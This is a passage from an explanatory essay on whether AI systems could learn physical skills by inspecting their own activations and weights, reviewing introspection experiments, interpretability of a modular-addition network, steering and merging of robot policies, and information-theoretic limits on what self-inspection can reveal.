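Several researchers have adapted human neurofeedback to language models. This is a more direct test of whether self-inspection could help a system learn.

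In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed each model a series of sentences labeled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations. The researchers chose one direction, a weighted combination of thousands of activations, and labeled a sentence 1 if it scored high in that direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence.

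Models improved as they saw more examples, but their performance depended heavily on the direction. They did best with one that had an obvious meaning, separating moral from immoral behaviour, and worse with directions along which their activations varied little. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them. If the same is true of physical skills, a policy could depend on directions that a model cannot report.

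Even the successes may not involve a model inspecting its own computations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a model assigns to words before it has processed them. For the directions without an obvious meaning, these classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did or better. For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting a direction to them, which broke the link with meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common answer. In the original experiment, a model could have done well just by detecting that the sentences labelled 1 described good behaviour.

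Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test, closer to the decoded neurofeedback that Shibata and Watanabe used on people. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and get the highest score it could, without telling it how they calculated the score. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the sentence seemed in the model's activations. Because the words never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations. Each session lasted 50 turns.

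The researchers tested four models this way, with up to 256 sentences from each of three collections. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and collections. In the main example, the probe's readings gradually became more positive whether the researchers rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or gave random scores. The models were therefore drifting and mostly not responding to the feedback.

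Shibata's volunteers did better, but the comparison slightly favours people. The volunteers practised for several days and their brains could change, while the models had fixed weights and got all their feedback in one conversation. The probes were also only 73 percent accurate on average, so the models were trying to improve a noisy score.

Language models have some control over their activations when someone tells them in words what to aim for. When Lindsey asked models to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, their activations moved towards the pattern for "aquariums". But a learner of a tacit skill gets a score, such as how long it stayed upright, and nobody can tell it in words which internal state would improve that score. Gradient descent routinely handles this problem, which makes the failure in Aoki and colleagues' experiment more striking.

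### A network that experiments on itself

A system could also learn about itself by changing something inside itself and observing the result. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this self-interventional learning. The system switches off some of its own parts, measures how much its output changes, and uses the results to fit a self-model, which predicts the effects of changes it hasn't tried.

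Tomaszewski built small circuits of 24 parts, gave each part a role and hid the roles from the learning program. Some parts were critical. Others came in pairs that backed each other up, or in pairs that only worked together. Removing parts one at a time cannot reveal these relationships, so the program also removed pairs and calculated an interaction:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

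Suppose two parts back each other up. Removing either one has an effect of 0.01, because the other takes over, and removing both has an effect of 0.30. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.01, or 0.28. If two parts only work together, removing either one has the same effect as removing both. If that effect is 0.30, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30, or −0.30.

In the first experiment, the program made 88 changes to each of 20 circuits. It recognised the positive interaction in 58 of the 60 backup pairs, including pairs it had never removed together. It found the critical parts perfectly, but so did much simpler methods, such as looking for large weights. It identified almost none of the pairs that only worked together.

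The second experiment tested whether the self-model improved with experience. As the number of pairs the program had removed rose from 4 to 56, its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. Choosing pairs that looked informative did not lead to faster learning than picking them at random.

The third experiment is the most relevant to learning by self-inspection, because the program had to use what it knew. It had to switch off one of six pairs while doing as little harm as possible, and it made nine such decisions for each of 30 circuits. Tomaszewski measured the results by regret:

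regret = (harm of the chosen pair − harm of the best pair) ÷ (harm of the worst pair − harm of the best pair)

Regret is 0 for a perfect choice and 1 for the worst possible choice. The program's average regret was 0.383 when it chose at random instead of using its self-model, and 0.261 when it used the self-model. A plain memory, which looked up the effect of removing each part by itself and added the two numbers, did nearly as well, with 0.286. The difference between this and the self-model was not statistically significant.

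| Type of decision | Regret using the self-model | Regret using plain memory |
|---|---|---|
| Involving backup pairs | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Involving pairs that only work together | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Other | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All decisions | 0.261 | 0.286 |

The averages hide a large difference between two kinds of cases. When backup pairs mattered, the self-model was almost perfect, while the plain memory treated each of those parts as harmless. In ordinary cases, where the effects did add up, the self-model made mistakes that simple addition avoided. A sensible system would use both, but it would need a way to tell which kind of decision it faced.

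Tomaszewski had earlier tried a related method on networks that classify images. The system experimented on itself, then used predictions from those experiments to choose which parts to reinforce against damage. On pictures of clothing, accuracy stayed about half a percentage point higher than when the system chose only among repairs it had tried directly. On a harder set of photographs, with a different kind of network, the two approaches performed almost the same over 82 runs. Dropout, a standard training method that randomly switches off parts of a network while it learns, beat the self-experimenting system on those photographs by more than four percentage points.

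These results are probably the closest anyone has come to testing the unlocked-brain argument directly, and they give it only modest support. The system learned facts about itself that nobody had told it, and these improved its decisions. But the self-model was a separate statistical program attached to a small artificial circuit, so the circuit didn't understand itself in any ordinary sense. The system also learned no new skill, only which of its parts it could do without. That knowledge would help a robot that can already ride keep riding after damage, but it wouldn't teach a robot to ride.

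### Does it have to be introspection?

Some philosophers would deny that any of these systems introspect. On some views, introspection requires a state about another state, such as the thought "I am guessing" in addition to the guess. Singh and colleagues argue that no experiment has yet established that language models have such states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some threshold would detect many injections correctly, but it would only be reacting to a measurement, as a smoke alarm does.

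Lindsey accepts much of this. He counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so the model can't simply infer the state from its own earlier words. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, though he acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

The objection is a good one if the question is whether language models have minds like ours, but it matters much less for learning. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions systems that model the uncertainty of their own perception, and notes that calling this introspection suggests consciousness less strongly than it does with language models. A robot that can detect that its lean sensor is unreliable can ride more cautiously, whether or not this counts as introspection.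 Tomaszewski doesn't claim that the self-experimenting circuits introspect, but their decisions still improved.

A learner needs accurate information that it can act on and couldn't get more easily elsewhere. The smoke-alarm program could provide such information to a robot riding a bicycle. If the robot's activations became unusual shortly before each fall, a simple threshold could signal when to slow down. To stay up at the same speed, the robot would also need information about which way to steer, which the alarm doesn't provide.

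## Can a skill be read out of a network's weights, or copied without being understood?

An AI could study how it does something by saving a copy of its weights, recording its activations and analysing both with interpretability tools, rather than relying on its own impressions. Researchers use these tools to try to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. How well the tools work is a good test of premise 3, that an AI can understand what it can read.

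### A network that adds by rotation

One of the field's clearest successes involves a very small skill. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. A sum that passes 112 starts again at 0, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it abruptly began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

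Nobody had told the network how to add, and it didn't do it the way people do. When Nanda and colleagues analysed its weights, they found that it placed each number on a circle, using a sine and a cosine, and added two numbers by combining their rotations. The rule is a standard one from trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* × cos *wb* − sin *wa* × sin *wb*

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is a frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. One of the network's frequencies was 14 × 360/113, or about 44.6 degrees per step. At that frequency, 100 lands at about 140 degrees (after 12 full turns) and 20 lands at about 172 degrees (after two). Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139, so the rule gives

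(−0.768 × −0.990) − (0.640 × 0.139) ≈ 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67

The right answer, 7, is at about 312 degrees, whose cosine is also 0.67. The network therefore reaches the right place on the circle without carrying a digit or subtracting 113.

A matching rule for sines gives the other coordinate. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost exactly a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998, while the correct answer, 7, scores 1. The network separates them better by adding up the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

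Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of the weights, because they show that the network depends on the method the researchers described.

Their analysis also showed that the machinery for adding grew gradually while the network still seemed, from its answers, to be only memorising. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. A learner that could see this happening in itself would have a reason to keep practising even when its results weren't improving, an advantage that a frustrated beginner on a bicycle doesn't have.

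But this network was unusually easy to read. It had fewer than a quarter of a million weights, the researchers knew exactly what its task was, and they could test it on every possible input. An explanation of one network may also be wrong for another that does the same job. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for modular addition. (A circuit is a group of parts in a network that carry out a computation together.)

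### Why a large network is harder to read

By late 2026, researchers could do some of this with much larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they can extract recognisable features, such as a pattern that responds to one breed of dog, from networks with billions of weights, and that they have traced circuits for particular tasks. But it also reports that current methods leave many behaviours partly unexplained. The most detailed methods can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models, while those that need little, such as probes, give only a coarse picture.

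Also, in several of these methods, researchers train a simpler network to imitate part of the original and then interpret the simpler network instead. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so an accurate description of the imitation may be wrong about the original. An AI that used these tools on itself could end up with a false account of its own skill, much as Claude did when it said it carried the 1.

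Size is a problem too. Suppose a language model has a trillion weights and can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Even if each weight took up only one token, the model would need

1,000,000,000,000 weights ÷ 1,000,000 tokens per context = 1,000,000 contexts

The AI could fit only a millionth of the weights in its context at once, so it would have to fill the context a million times to see each weight once. At 1,000 tokens a second, this would take almost 32 years.

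A model could avoid this by writing programs that search its weights and return short summaries, but it would have to know what kind of summary to ask for. All the weights of the addition network would fit into a single context of a million tokens, but a plain list of them would still look like noise. Nanda and colleagues made progress by using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to reduce a large table of numbers to a handful of frequencies.

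### Looking inside robot policies

Research on how robot policies work internally is much newer than research on how networks add numbers, which is not a physical skill. Most of the robot research deals with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Engineers usually make a VLA by further training a model that has already learned from images and text, using recordings of robots at work.

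In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons linked to words such as "slow" and "up". Each neuron they studied adds a fixed pattern to the network's computation, and they translated each pattern into the words it made most likely. Then, without retraining the network, they held groups of these neurons at a fixed level while the robot worked. In simulation, a robot arm moved about 28 percent further on average when they turned up "fast" neurons than when they turned up "slow" ones.

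They also tried this with a real arm, which had to put a toy penguin in a basket. Turning up "low" neurons gave the lowest path, but turning up "high" neurons made little difference. In a second test with a toy seal, turning up "slow" neurons led to smaller movements, while "fast" neurons again changed little. Random groups of neurons had hardly any effect, so the neurons' meanings seem to matter. In the seal test, though, the arm carried out only the unsteered policy's movements, and the researchers compared these with what the steered versions would have done. The test therefore doesn't show that the arm could have finished the job at the slower speed.

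These neurons control the manner of a movement, much as an instructor can tell a cyclist to slow down. Knowing what they do doesn't explain how the arm grasps a penguin. Häon and colleagues also warn that one label can cover different things, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

Different policies also process the same information in different places. Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) gave two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, altered instructions, such as "right" in place of "left". To measure how much a layer affected the movement, they copied its activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with the altered one. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and only weakly to the names of objects that weren't there. The effect was mostly in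 the early layers that take in the instruction in GR00T, but was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones in π0.5. A quicker, approximate version of the test agreed closely with the full version on GR00T but not on π0.5, so a tool that works on one policy may be unreliable on another. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the inner workings of VLAs as still largely a black box.

Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on the late activations of five vision-language-action models. The probes classified the kind of instruction each model had received with more than 99 percent accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. A robot that found such an instruction in its own activations could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it was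 obeying.

### A robot that learned from its own activations

In an older experiment, self-inspection helped somewhat even though nobody interpreted what was inspected. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, by Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and put it somewhere else. A network had to learn which of three behaviours (approach, grasp or retract) to use at each moment. The researchers recorded 256 activations from an earlier part of the system and trained another network to compress them into 50 numbers, which they gave to the network that chose the behaviours, alongside its usual input.

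With this extra input, the robot reached an 80 percent success rate after about 700 attempts instead of about 2,000. When the choosing network received only the compressed numbers, it learned about as fast, but its success rate was slightly lower than the original system's. The compressed numbers also helped in most cases when the researchers added noise to the robot's sensors.

This is the most direct evidence from robotics that a system can learn faster by using information about itself, and it doesn't depend on premise 3, because nobody knew what the 50 numbers meant. But the 700 attempts don't include all the work involved, because the researchers had already trained the compressing network on activations from 2,000 earlier episodes, which relied on expert demonstrations. The arm could also already approach, grasp and retract, so it only learned faster when to switch between those skills.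 Some of the benefit may have come just from adding another pretrained network.

### Replaying a movement

If a skill is so hard to read, copying it without reading it may be better. Copying all the weights is enough when two robots have identical bodies. Copying the activations from a successful attempt is much less useful, as Grant and colleagues' main experiment shows.

In one experiment, researchers recorded the activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model during one task, then wrote them into the same model while it was processing a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements 99.6 percent of the time over 1,968 episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6 percent of them. The effect was weaker in some other models, at 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5.

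The researchers then tried π0.5 on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl:

| What they wrote into the policy | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations recorded during the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

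Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up another block if one was there, and otherwise closed on empty air. Without the copied activations, the same policy went to the object's new position. A large part of the skill is adjusting to where things are, and the recording did not contain that part. Replaying a recording of someone's steering on a bicycle would fail for the same reason, since the next ride would have different bumps and gusts of wind.

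Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies tie their movements to fixed positions in the workspace. Their experiment may exaggerate this, because they overwrote layers near the end of π0.5's 18-layer action module, where the network may already have turned "the toy" into a place to reach for. Earlier parts of a VLA seem to represent the goal separately. In four of the five models, the researchers could make the robot choose the right goal without any instruction by editing the part that processes images and language.

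### Adding and merging weights

Weights are more promising to copy than activations, because they also determine how a policy responds when something changes. Engineers can even copy part of what a network has learned, using a method called task arithmetic. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MergeVLA*, define the quantity it relies on, a task vector:

task vector = weights after training on the task − weights before

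Adding this difference to another copy of the original network should give it the skill, and adding several differences should give it several skills.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, used a similar subtraction to adapt a robot policy to a new camera angle or a similar robot arm from one demonstration of one task. Ordinary training on that demonstration mostly taught the policy the demonstrated task, and the policy then did badly on its other tasks in the new setting.

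They therefore trained two copies on the same task, one in the old setting and one in the new. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 and moves to 2.3 in the old setting and 2.8 in the new one. The change of 0.3 mostly reflects the task, while the change of 0.8 reflects both the task and the new setting. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.8 leaves 0.5 for the new setting, and adding that to the original weight gives 2.5. Doing the same for every weight should adapt the policy without making it forget its other tasks. Real weight changes are noisy, so Kang and colleagues also filtered out parts of the old-setting change that didn't line up with the new-setting change. In simulation and on real robots, their method did better than earlier ways of adapting a policy from one demonstration.

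The engineers only had to know which two copies to compare, not what any of the weights did. They still needed a demonstration in the new setting, because the old weights contained no information about it.

Combining very different skills is harder. In a simple controller, the weights for an ordinary bicycle and for Sandlin's backwards bicycle have opposite signs and average to zero, so a controller with the averaged weights wouldn't steer at all. Something similar seems to happen in large policies. Fu and colleagues used standard methods to merge VLAs that had each learned different manipulation tasks, and every merged policy had a success rate of zero.

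The MergeVLA paper found two reasons that merging failed. With one common merging method, about three-quarters of the weights examined were useful for only one of the tasks. The final layers of the action modules, which produce movements, had also become very different from one another. Fixing the first problem alone left the success rate at zero. The redesigned system switches off changes that don't suit the current task and leaves out the layers that had spread differences through the action module. It also keeps a separate final block for each task and a procedure for choosing the right one. It succeeded in 90.2 percent of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, partly because it left the conflicting parts unmerged.

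Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMerge-OPD*, had the same trouble when they merged two specialist policies for a humanoid robot. One could bend down and pick up an object, and the other could walk to close a door. The merged policy kept trying to walk when it should have stood still and bent down, and it failed all ten attempts to pick up the object. On a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), the two specialists' learned adjustments typically scored −0.73. The researchers then retrained the specialists in a way that reduced this conflict, raising the score to −0.31, and the new merged policy succeeded in three of ten attempts.

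Merging the weights provided a useful starting point, but practice made the biggest difference. The merged policy acted in the environment, and the training procedure corrected it at each point using the movements the specialists would have made. After this training, it succeeded in 26 of 30 trials across the whole-body tasks, compared with 22 when the same merged policy was trained on demonstrations of all the tasks together.

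Merging seems to work better for adapting a policy than for combining very different ones. *χ₀* (2026) mentions RETAIN, a method that uses merging to adapt a VLA to a new task while preserving more of its general skills. The system in *χ₀* also merges policies, and its designers choose a mixture by testing the candidates on examples of a robot recovering from mistakes. This is a sensible way to choose, but it requires no insight into the weights.

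### Writing a policy from a description

Another approach produces new weights directly. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs some or all of another network's weights. *HyperVLA* (2025) uses one to generate a different robot policy for each task. *TeNet* (2026) generates small policies from written descriptions and needs no demonstrations of a new task. Make-An-Agent, an earlier system that *TeNet* cites, starts from an example of the desired behaviour instead.

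According to *DISC* (2026), predicting all of a policy's weights in one step doesn't work well because the weights depend on one another, and weights that are plausible individually can make a useless controller together. *DISC* instead generates a rough version and then refines it, all within a single pass through the hypernetwork, with no further training or demonstrations.

The hypernetwork turns a description into a skill, which looks a lot like premise 4 in action, but it had already learned to do this from examples. *DISC* trained it by having the generated policies predict actions for many example tasks and using the errors to adjust the hypernetwork. It learned which weights tend to go with which instructions, so it should do best on tasks similar to those examples. A hypernetwork trained on robot arms probably couldn't write a policy for riding a bicycle. The hypernetwork also doesn't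 supply the understanding that premise 3 requires, because it is another large network that somebody would have to interpret.

### What carries over to a different body

Kang and colleagues' method can adapt a policy from one robot arm, the Panda, to another, the UR5e, but the two arms are similar and do the same tasks. If the new robot has a different number of motors, the old network may not have the right number of outputs.

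A general policy can fail on a new arm, even one of a familiar kind. Häon and colleagues tested the model π0-FAST on a real arm, in a setup that its training data did not include, and at first it couldn't reasonably do the tasks. The researchers had to train it further on 75 recordings of the penguin task and 120 of the seal task. After that, turning up the neurons linked to "slow" and "low" still had the expected effect. The link between words and ways of moving therefore seems to have carried over to the new arm, while the model had to learn to control this particular arm from new data. But the researchers deliberately included slow, fast, high and low movements in the recordings, so the new training may partly explain why the neurons had such a clear effect.

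Grant and colleagues found a similar division inside some VLAs, with goals mostly in the part that handles language and images and movements mostly in the action module. This could help an AI move a skill to a new robot, because it could keep the first part and retrain the action module. In riding a bicycle, though, the goal is to stay upright and go somewhere, and nearly all the difficulty is in the movements.

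### If engineers can't read it, can the AI?

Engineers already have the access described in premise 2, but after years of work they still can't explain most of what the largest networks do. An AI that inspected itself would see the same numbers, so the engineers' difficulty is evidence that the AI would find it difficult too. This symmetry argument is a good reply to the view that access alone is enough, but it is weaker against the view that the AI would be better than the engineers at interpreting the numbers.

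There is some evidence that a better reader would succeed. Earlier research suggested that small networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime number than to add, because the multiplication networks' weights seemed to involve every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this apparent mess came from analyzing the weights with the wrong kind of Fourier transform. The right one showed that a network that multiplied modulo 113 used only a few frequencies and converted multiplication into addition, as logarithms do.

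Multiplication modulo 7 is a smaller example. Here 2 is equivalent to 3² (9 − 7), and 6 is equivalent to 3³ (27 − 21). To multiply 2 by 6, the network can use rotations to add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵. That is 243, which leaves 5 when divided by 7, just as 2 × 6 = 12 does.

So a network can contain a neat method even when capable people can't read it. A more capable AI might find the right tool sooner. But mathematicians already understood discrete logarithms, and nobody knows whether an equally neat description exists for gripping a toy or tying a knot. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of the cases they tested, depending on the model, which suggests that these policies spread each concept over several features. That would make a short explanation harder to find, though it doesn't rule one out.

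A shortage of labour is also part of the engineers' difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this shortage the field's most pressing challenge and argues that using models to interpret their predecessors is probably the only way to make trillion-parameter systems fully transparent. AI agents have begun to do such work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies one that designs its own experiments on circuits and refines its analysis as the results come in.

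Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how well agents explain what the parts of a circuit do. They used 84 small circuits with 163 parts, built from known programs so that each part had a correct answer. The agent observed a part, proposed what it did, and tested the idea by changing activations. If the test failed, the agent tried another idea.

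Of the four language models tested, the best at labelling parts chose the right role out of five for 79 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common role. The best at explaining whole circuits gave a correct description of what the circuit did in 83 percent of cases. The models did worse at describing the parts in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations at first, and more often went wrong in testing them, because they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed.

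Khan and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a circuit that Llama-3-8B learned in ordinary training and uses to add three numbers. Claude correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten parts. This is good evidence that AI can take over some of the work, and newer models would probably do better. But other researchers had already found the circuit, and finding one can be a large part of the job. They had also published their analysis, and Khan and colleagues warn that an agent may repeat a published explanation of a well-known circuit from memory.

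All of this would help an AI read any network, including its own. Li (*Introspective Interpretability*, 2024) expects an AI to have an extra advantage with its own network because it already uses the internal codes it has to explain. The experiments in which models described their own activations give this some support, although closely related models did about as well.

Li also points out that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so explanations that were correct at the start can become false during training. An outsider explaining the model doesn't have this problem. An AI could avoid it by studying a fixed copy of itself, but as the AI kept learning, it would become less like the copy and gradually lose the advantage of reading its own codes.

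## How much of a physical skill has to come from the world?

Even if an AI overcame these difficulties and could correctly explain what each of its weights did, it could learn from them only what they contained. Any information about bicycles in a network's weights came from data, such as the sensor readings from a simulated ride, and a theorem from information theory limits how much anyone can recover from them.

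### A limit on inspection

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. It applies to chains in which each step depends only on the one before, such as

environment → data → weights → conclusions from inspecting the weights

Information theorists measure how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*). This is the number of bits of uncertainty about *X* that a person gets rid of, on average, by learning *Y*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For the chain above, the theorem gives

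*I*(environment; conclusions) ≤ *I*(environment; weights) ≤ *I*(environment; data)

Each step can lose information about the environment but cannot add any. Photo-sharpening software has the same limit. If a photograph is too blurred to show a car's number plate, the software can draw a crisp plate, but its digits will be a guess based on other plates.

For the inequality to hold, "data" has to include everything that gave the network information about the world. A simulator counts, because engineers have to measure real things to make it accurate, as Fahmi and colleagues did when they dropped their robot. Facts that engineers build into the reward or the architecture count too. If the AI also consults a physics textbook while it inspects its weights, its conclusions can contain information that the weights don't.

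This rules out the boldest version of the unlocked-brain argument, in which an AI with no information about bicycles discovers how they behave by looking inward. It is a much weaker objection to moderate versions, because mutual information measures what an ideal reasoner could work out with unlimited time. By that measure, an encrypted film still contains the film, since someone with enough computing power could break the encryption, but nobody can watch it until then. The weights of Nanda and colleagues' network likewise contained a complete method for adding before anyone could read it. By inspecting itself, an AI might be able to develop a skill from information it already had but couldn't use.

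Inspection might also help an AI find gaps in its experience. If its training record contains only rides on dry roads, it can tell that it ought to try a wet one. It still has to ride on the wet road to learn what happens, but choosing its tests well can reduce the number it needs.

### One bit, then many

Suppose a robot knows its riding controller exactly, but the next bicycle may have either ordinary steering or reversed steering like Sandlin's. If both are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is

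−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

The robot's weights and training history are the same whether the bicycle steers normally or in reverse, so the robot can't find out which by inspecting them. If it turns the handlebars slightly to the right and looks at the front wheel, it gets the one bit of information it needs. It can then either use the controller as it is or reverse the sign of the torque.

Past experience can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. If nine bicycles in ten have ordinary steering, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, but a robot that always bets on ordinary steering will crash one bicycle in ten. Noisy sensors make the test less useful. If the robot misjudges which way the wheel turned one time in ten, it can cut its error rate to 2.8 percent by looking three times and going with the majority.

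Now suppose the robot also doesn't know the total mass it has to move or how much friction resists it. A forward push of *F* newtons produces an acceleration *a*:

*F* = *ma* + *R*

Here *m* is the mass and *R* is the force of friction. Suppose the robot pushes with 30 newtons and the load accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared. The load could have a mass of 20 kilograms with 20 newtons of friction, or 40 kilograms with 10 newtons. Repeating the same push won't show which is right, but a push of 50 newtons will, because the lighter load would accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 1.0.

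By inspecting its own model, the robot could find that its two explanations predict the same result for a 30-newton push and increasingly different results for harder ones, so it could go straight to testing a harder push. It would still need two different pushes to find two unknown numbers, and more if its sensors were noisy. When errors are random, halving the error of an average takes four times as many measurements.

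Some properties are harder to measure. A robot can find the limit of a tyre's grip only by making the tyre slip. If there are 16 equally likely levels of grip, and each trial reveals only whether the tyre slipped, the robot needs four trials (log₂ 16 = 4), each halving the remaining range. About half will end in a skid.

Grip also changes with the surface, the tyre pressure and the load. Ten surfaces, five pressures and four loads make 200 combinations. If the combinations were unrelated, the robot would need four trials for each, or 800 in all. If a simple law related them and the robot already knew its form, a few trials could be enough to find the law's constants and predict the rest. The number of trials therefore depends heavily on what the robot knows beforehand, so a robot that learns from very little practice may have needed a lot of information earlier.

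### How little practice can be enough

A standard test in robotics is to swing up a pole that hangs from a hinge on a cart, then balance it by moving the cart back and forth. In 2011, Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen reported that their program PILCO had learned to do this on a real cart after 17.5 seconds of practice. PILCO builds a model of how the cart and pole respond to each push and tracks how uncertain the model is. It accounts for that uncertainty when planning, so it is less likely to rely too heavily on a poor guess, and it updates the model after each attempt.

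PILCO is probably the best historical evidence that careful reasoning can replace a lot of practice. But its cart-and-pole task needs only one motor and only four numbers to describe the system at any moment. The program also starts with the assumption that similar situations usually have similar results. This is true of carts, so the program doesn't have to test every situation separately.

OpenAI's Dactyl (2018) was a human-like robot hand that learned to turn a block to any requested orientation. Its control program trained only in a simulator. Settings such as friction and mass varied from one attempt to the next, so the program had to learn to adjust to whichever hand and block it seemed to have. It adapted to the real hand within seconds, after about a hundred years of simulated experience that OpenAI's computers ran in about 50 hours.

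By 2026, robots were learning new tasks from very short demonstrations. In April, Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that GEN-1, a model from Generalist AI, needed roughly one hour of robot data to adapt to a new task and succeeded 99 percent of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64 percent for its predecessor.

Four months later, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that could attempt a task after a single example. A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording becomes part of the model's input. The robot then tries the task with the model's weights unchanged. On ten short tasks, it succeeded 59 percent of the time on average. After ten steps of gradient descent on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. Earlier robot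 models typically needed tens of thousands of steps.

The model had already been training for more than eight months on recordings of people at work in homes, warehouses and factories. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the earlier GEN-1 was trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. It also points out that a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp things from scratch and can only tell it what to do now. Generalist AI similarly compares such a demonstration to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows."

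That remark is the best starting point in recent robotics for the unlocked-brain argument. If a model can almost do a task, most of the information it needs is already in its weights, and an AI that could read its own weights well might find the skill without a demonstration. The ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent, which Generalist AI interprets as a slight rearrangement of existing knowledge.

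But a small change spread over a very large network can still contain a lot of information. The demonstrations moved the weights in a different direction for each task. To make the same change without them, an AI would have to work out the direction from what it had already learned.

The model can also combine what it knows in new ways. After five minutes of training on how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. When the researchers gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. They searched almost 1.9 million scenes from its earlier training and found nothing very similar. So although the information in the weights is limited, the model is not restricted to the particular movements in its training data, because the same facts about blocks and flat edges can support many different movements.

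### Tasks that an eight-year-old can do

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a harder set of tests, a humanoid Olympics of everyday chores, and expected some of them to take a year or more to solve. Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had trained its robots to do most of them. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots did the "gold medal" tasks in three of the five events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, they did the silver-medal tasks, turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag.

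The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average, and got 72 percent of the way through a task. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. The company also used the same new data to train a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never completed a task, and got 9 percent of the way through on average.

Physical Intelligence attributes the difference to what people leave out when they write. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because people can do it without being able to say how. A model trained only on text and pictures therefore has little information about such movements, however well it can read its own weights. Cook's riders show that people can sometimes describe the important part of a skill, so text may still be useful. But his network also needed a simulated bicycle that responded when it pushed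 the handlebars.

The robot missed the two gold medals because of its hardware, which it could not have changed by studying its controller. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could only peel an orange with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

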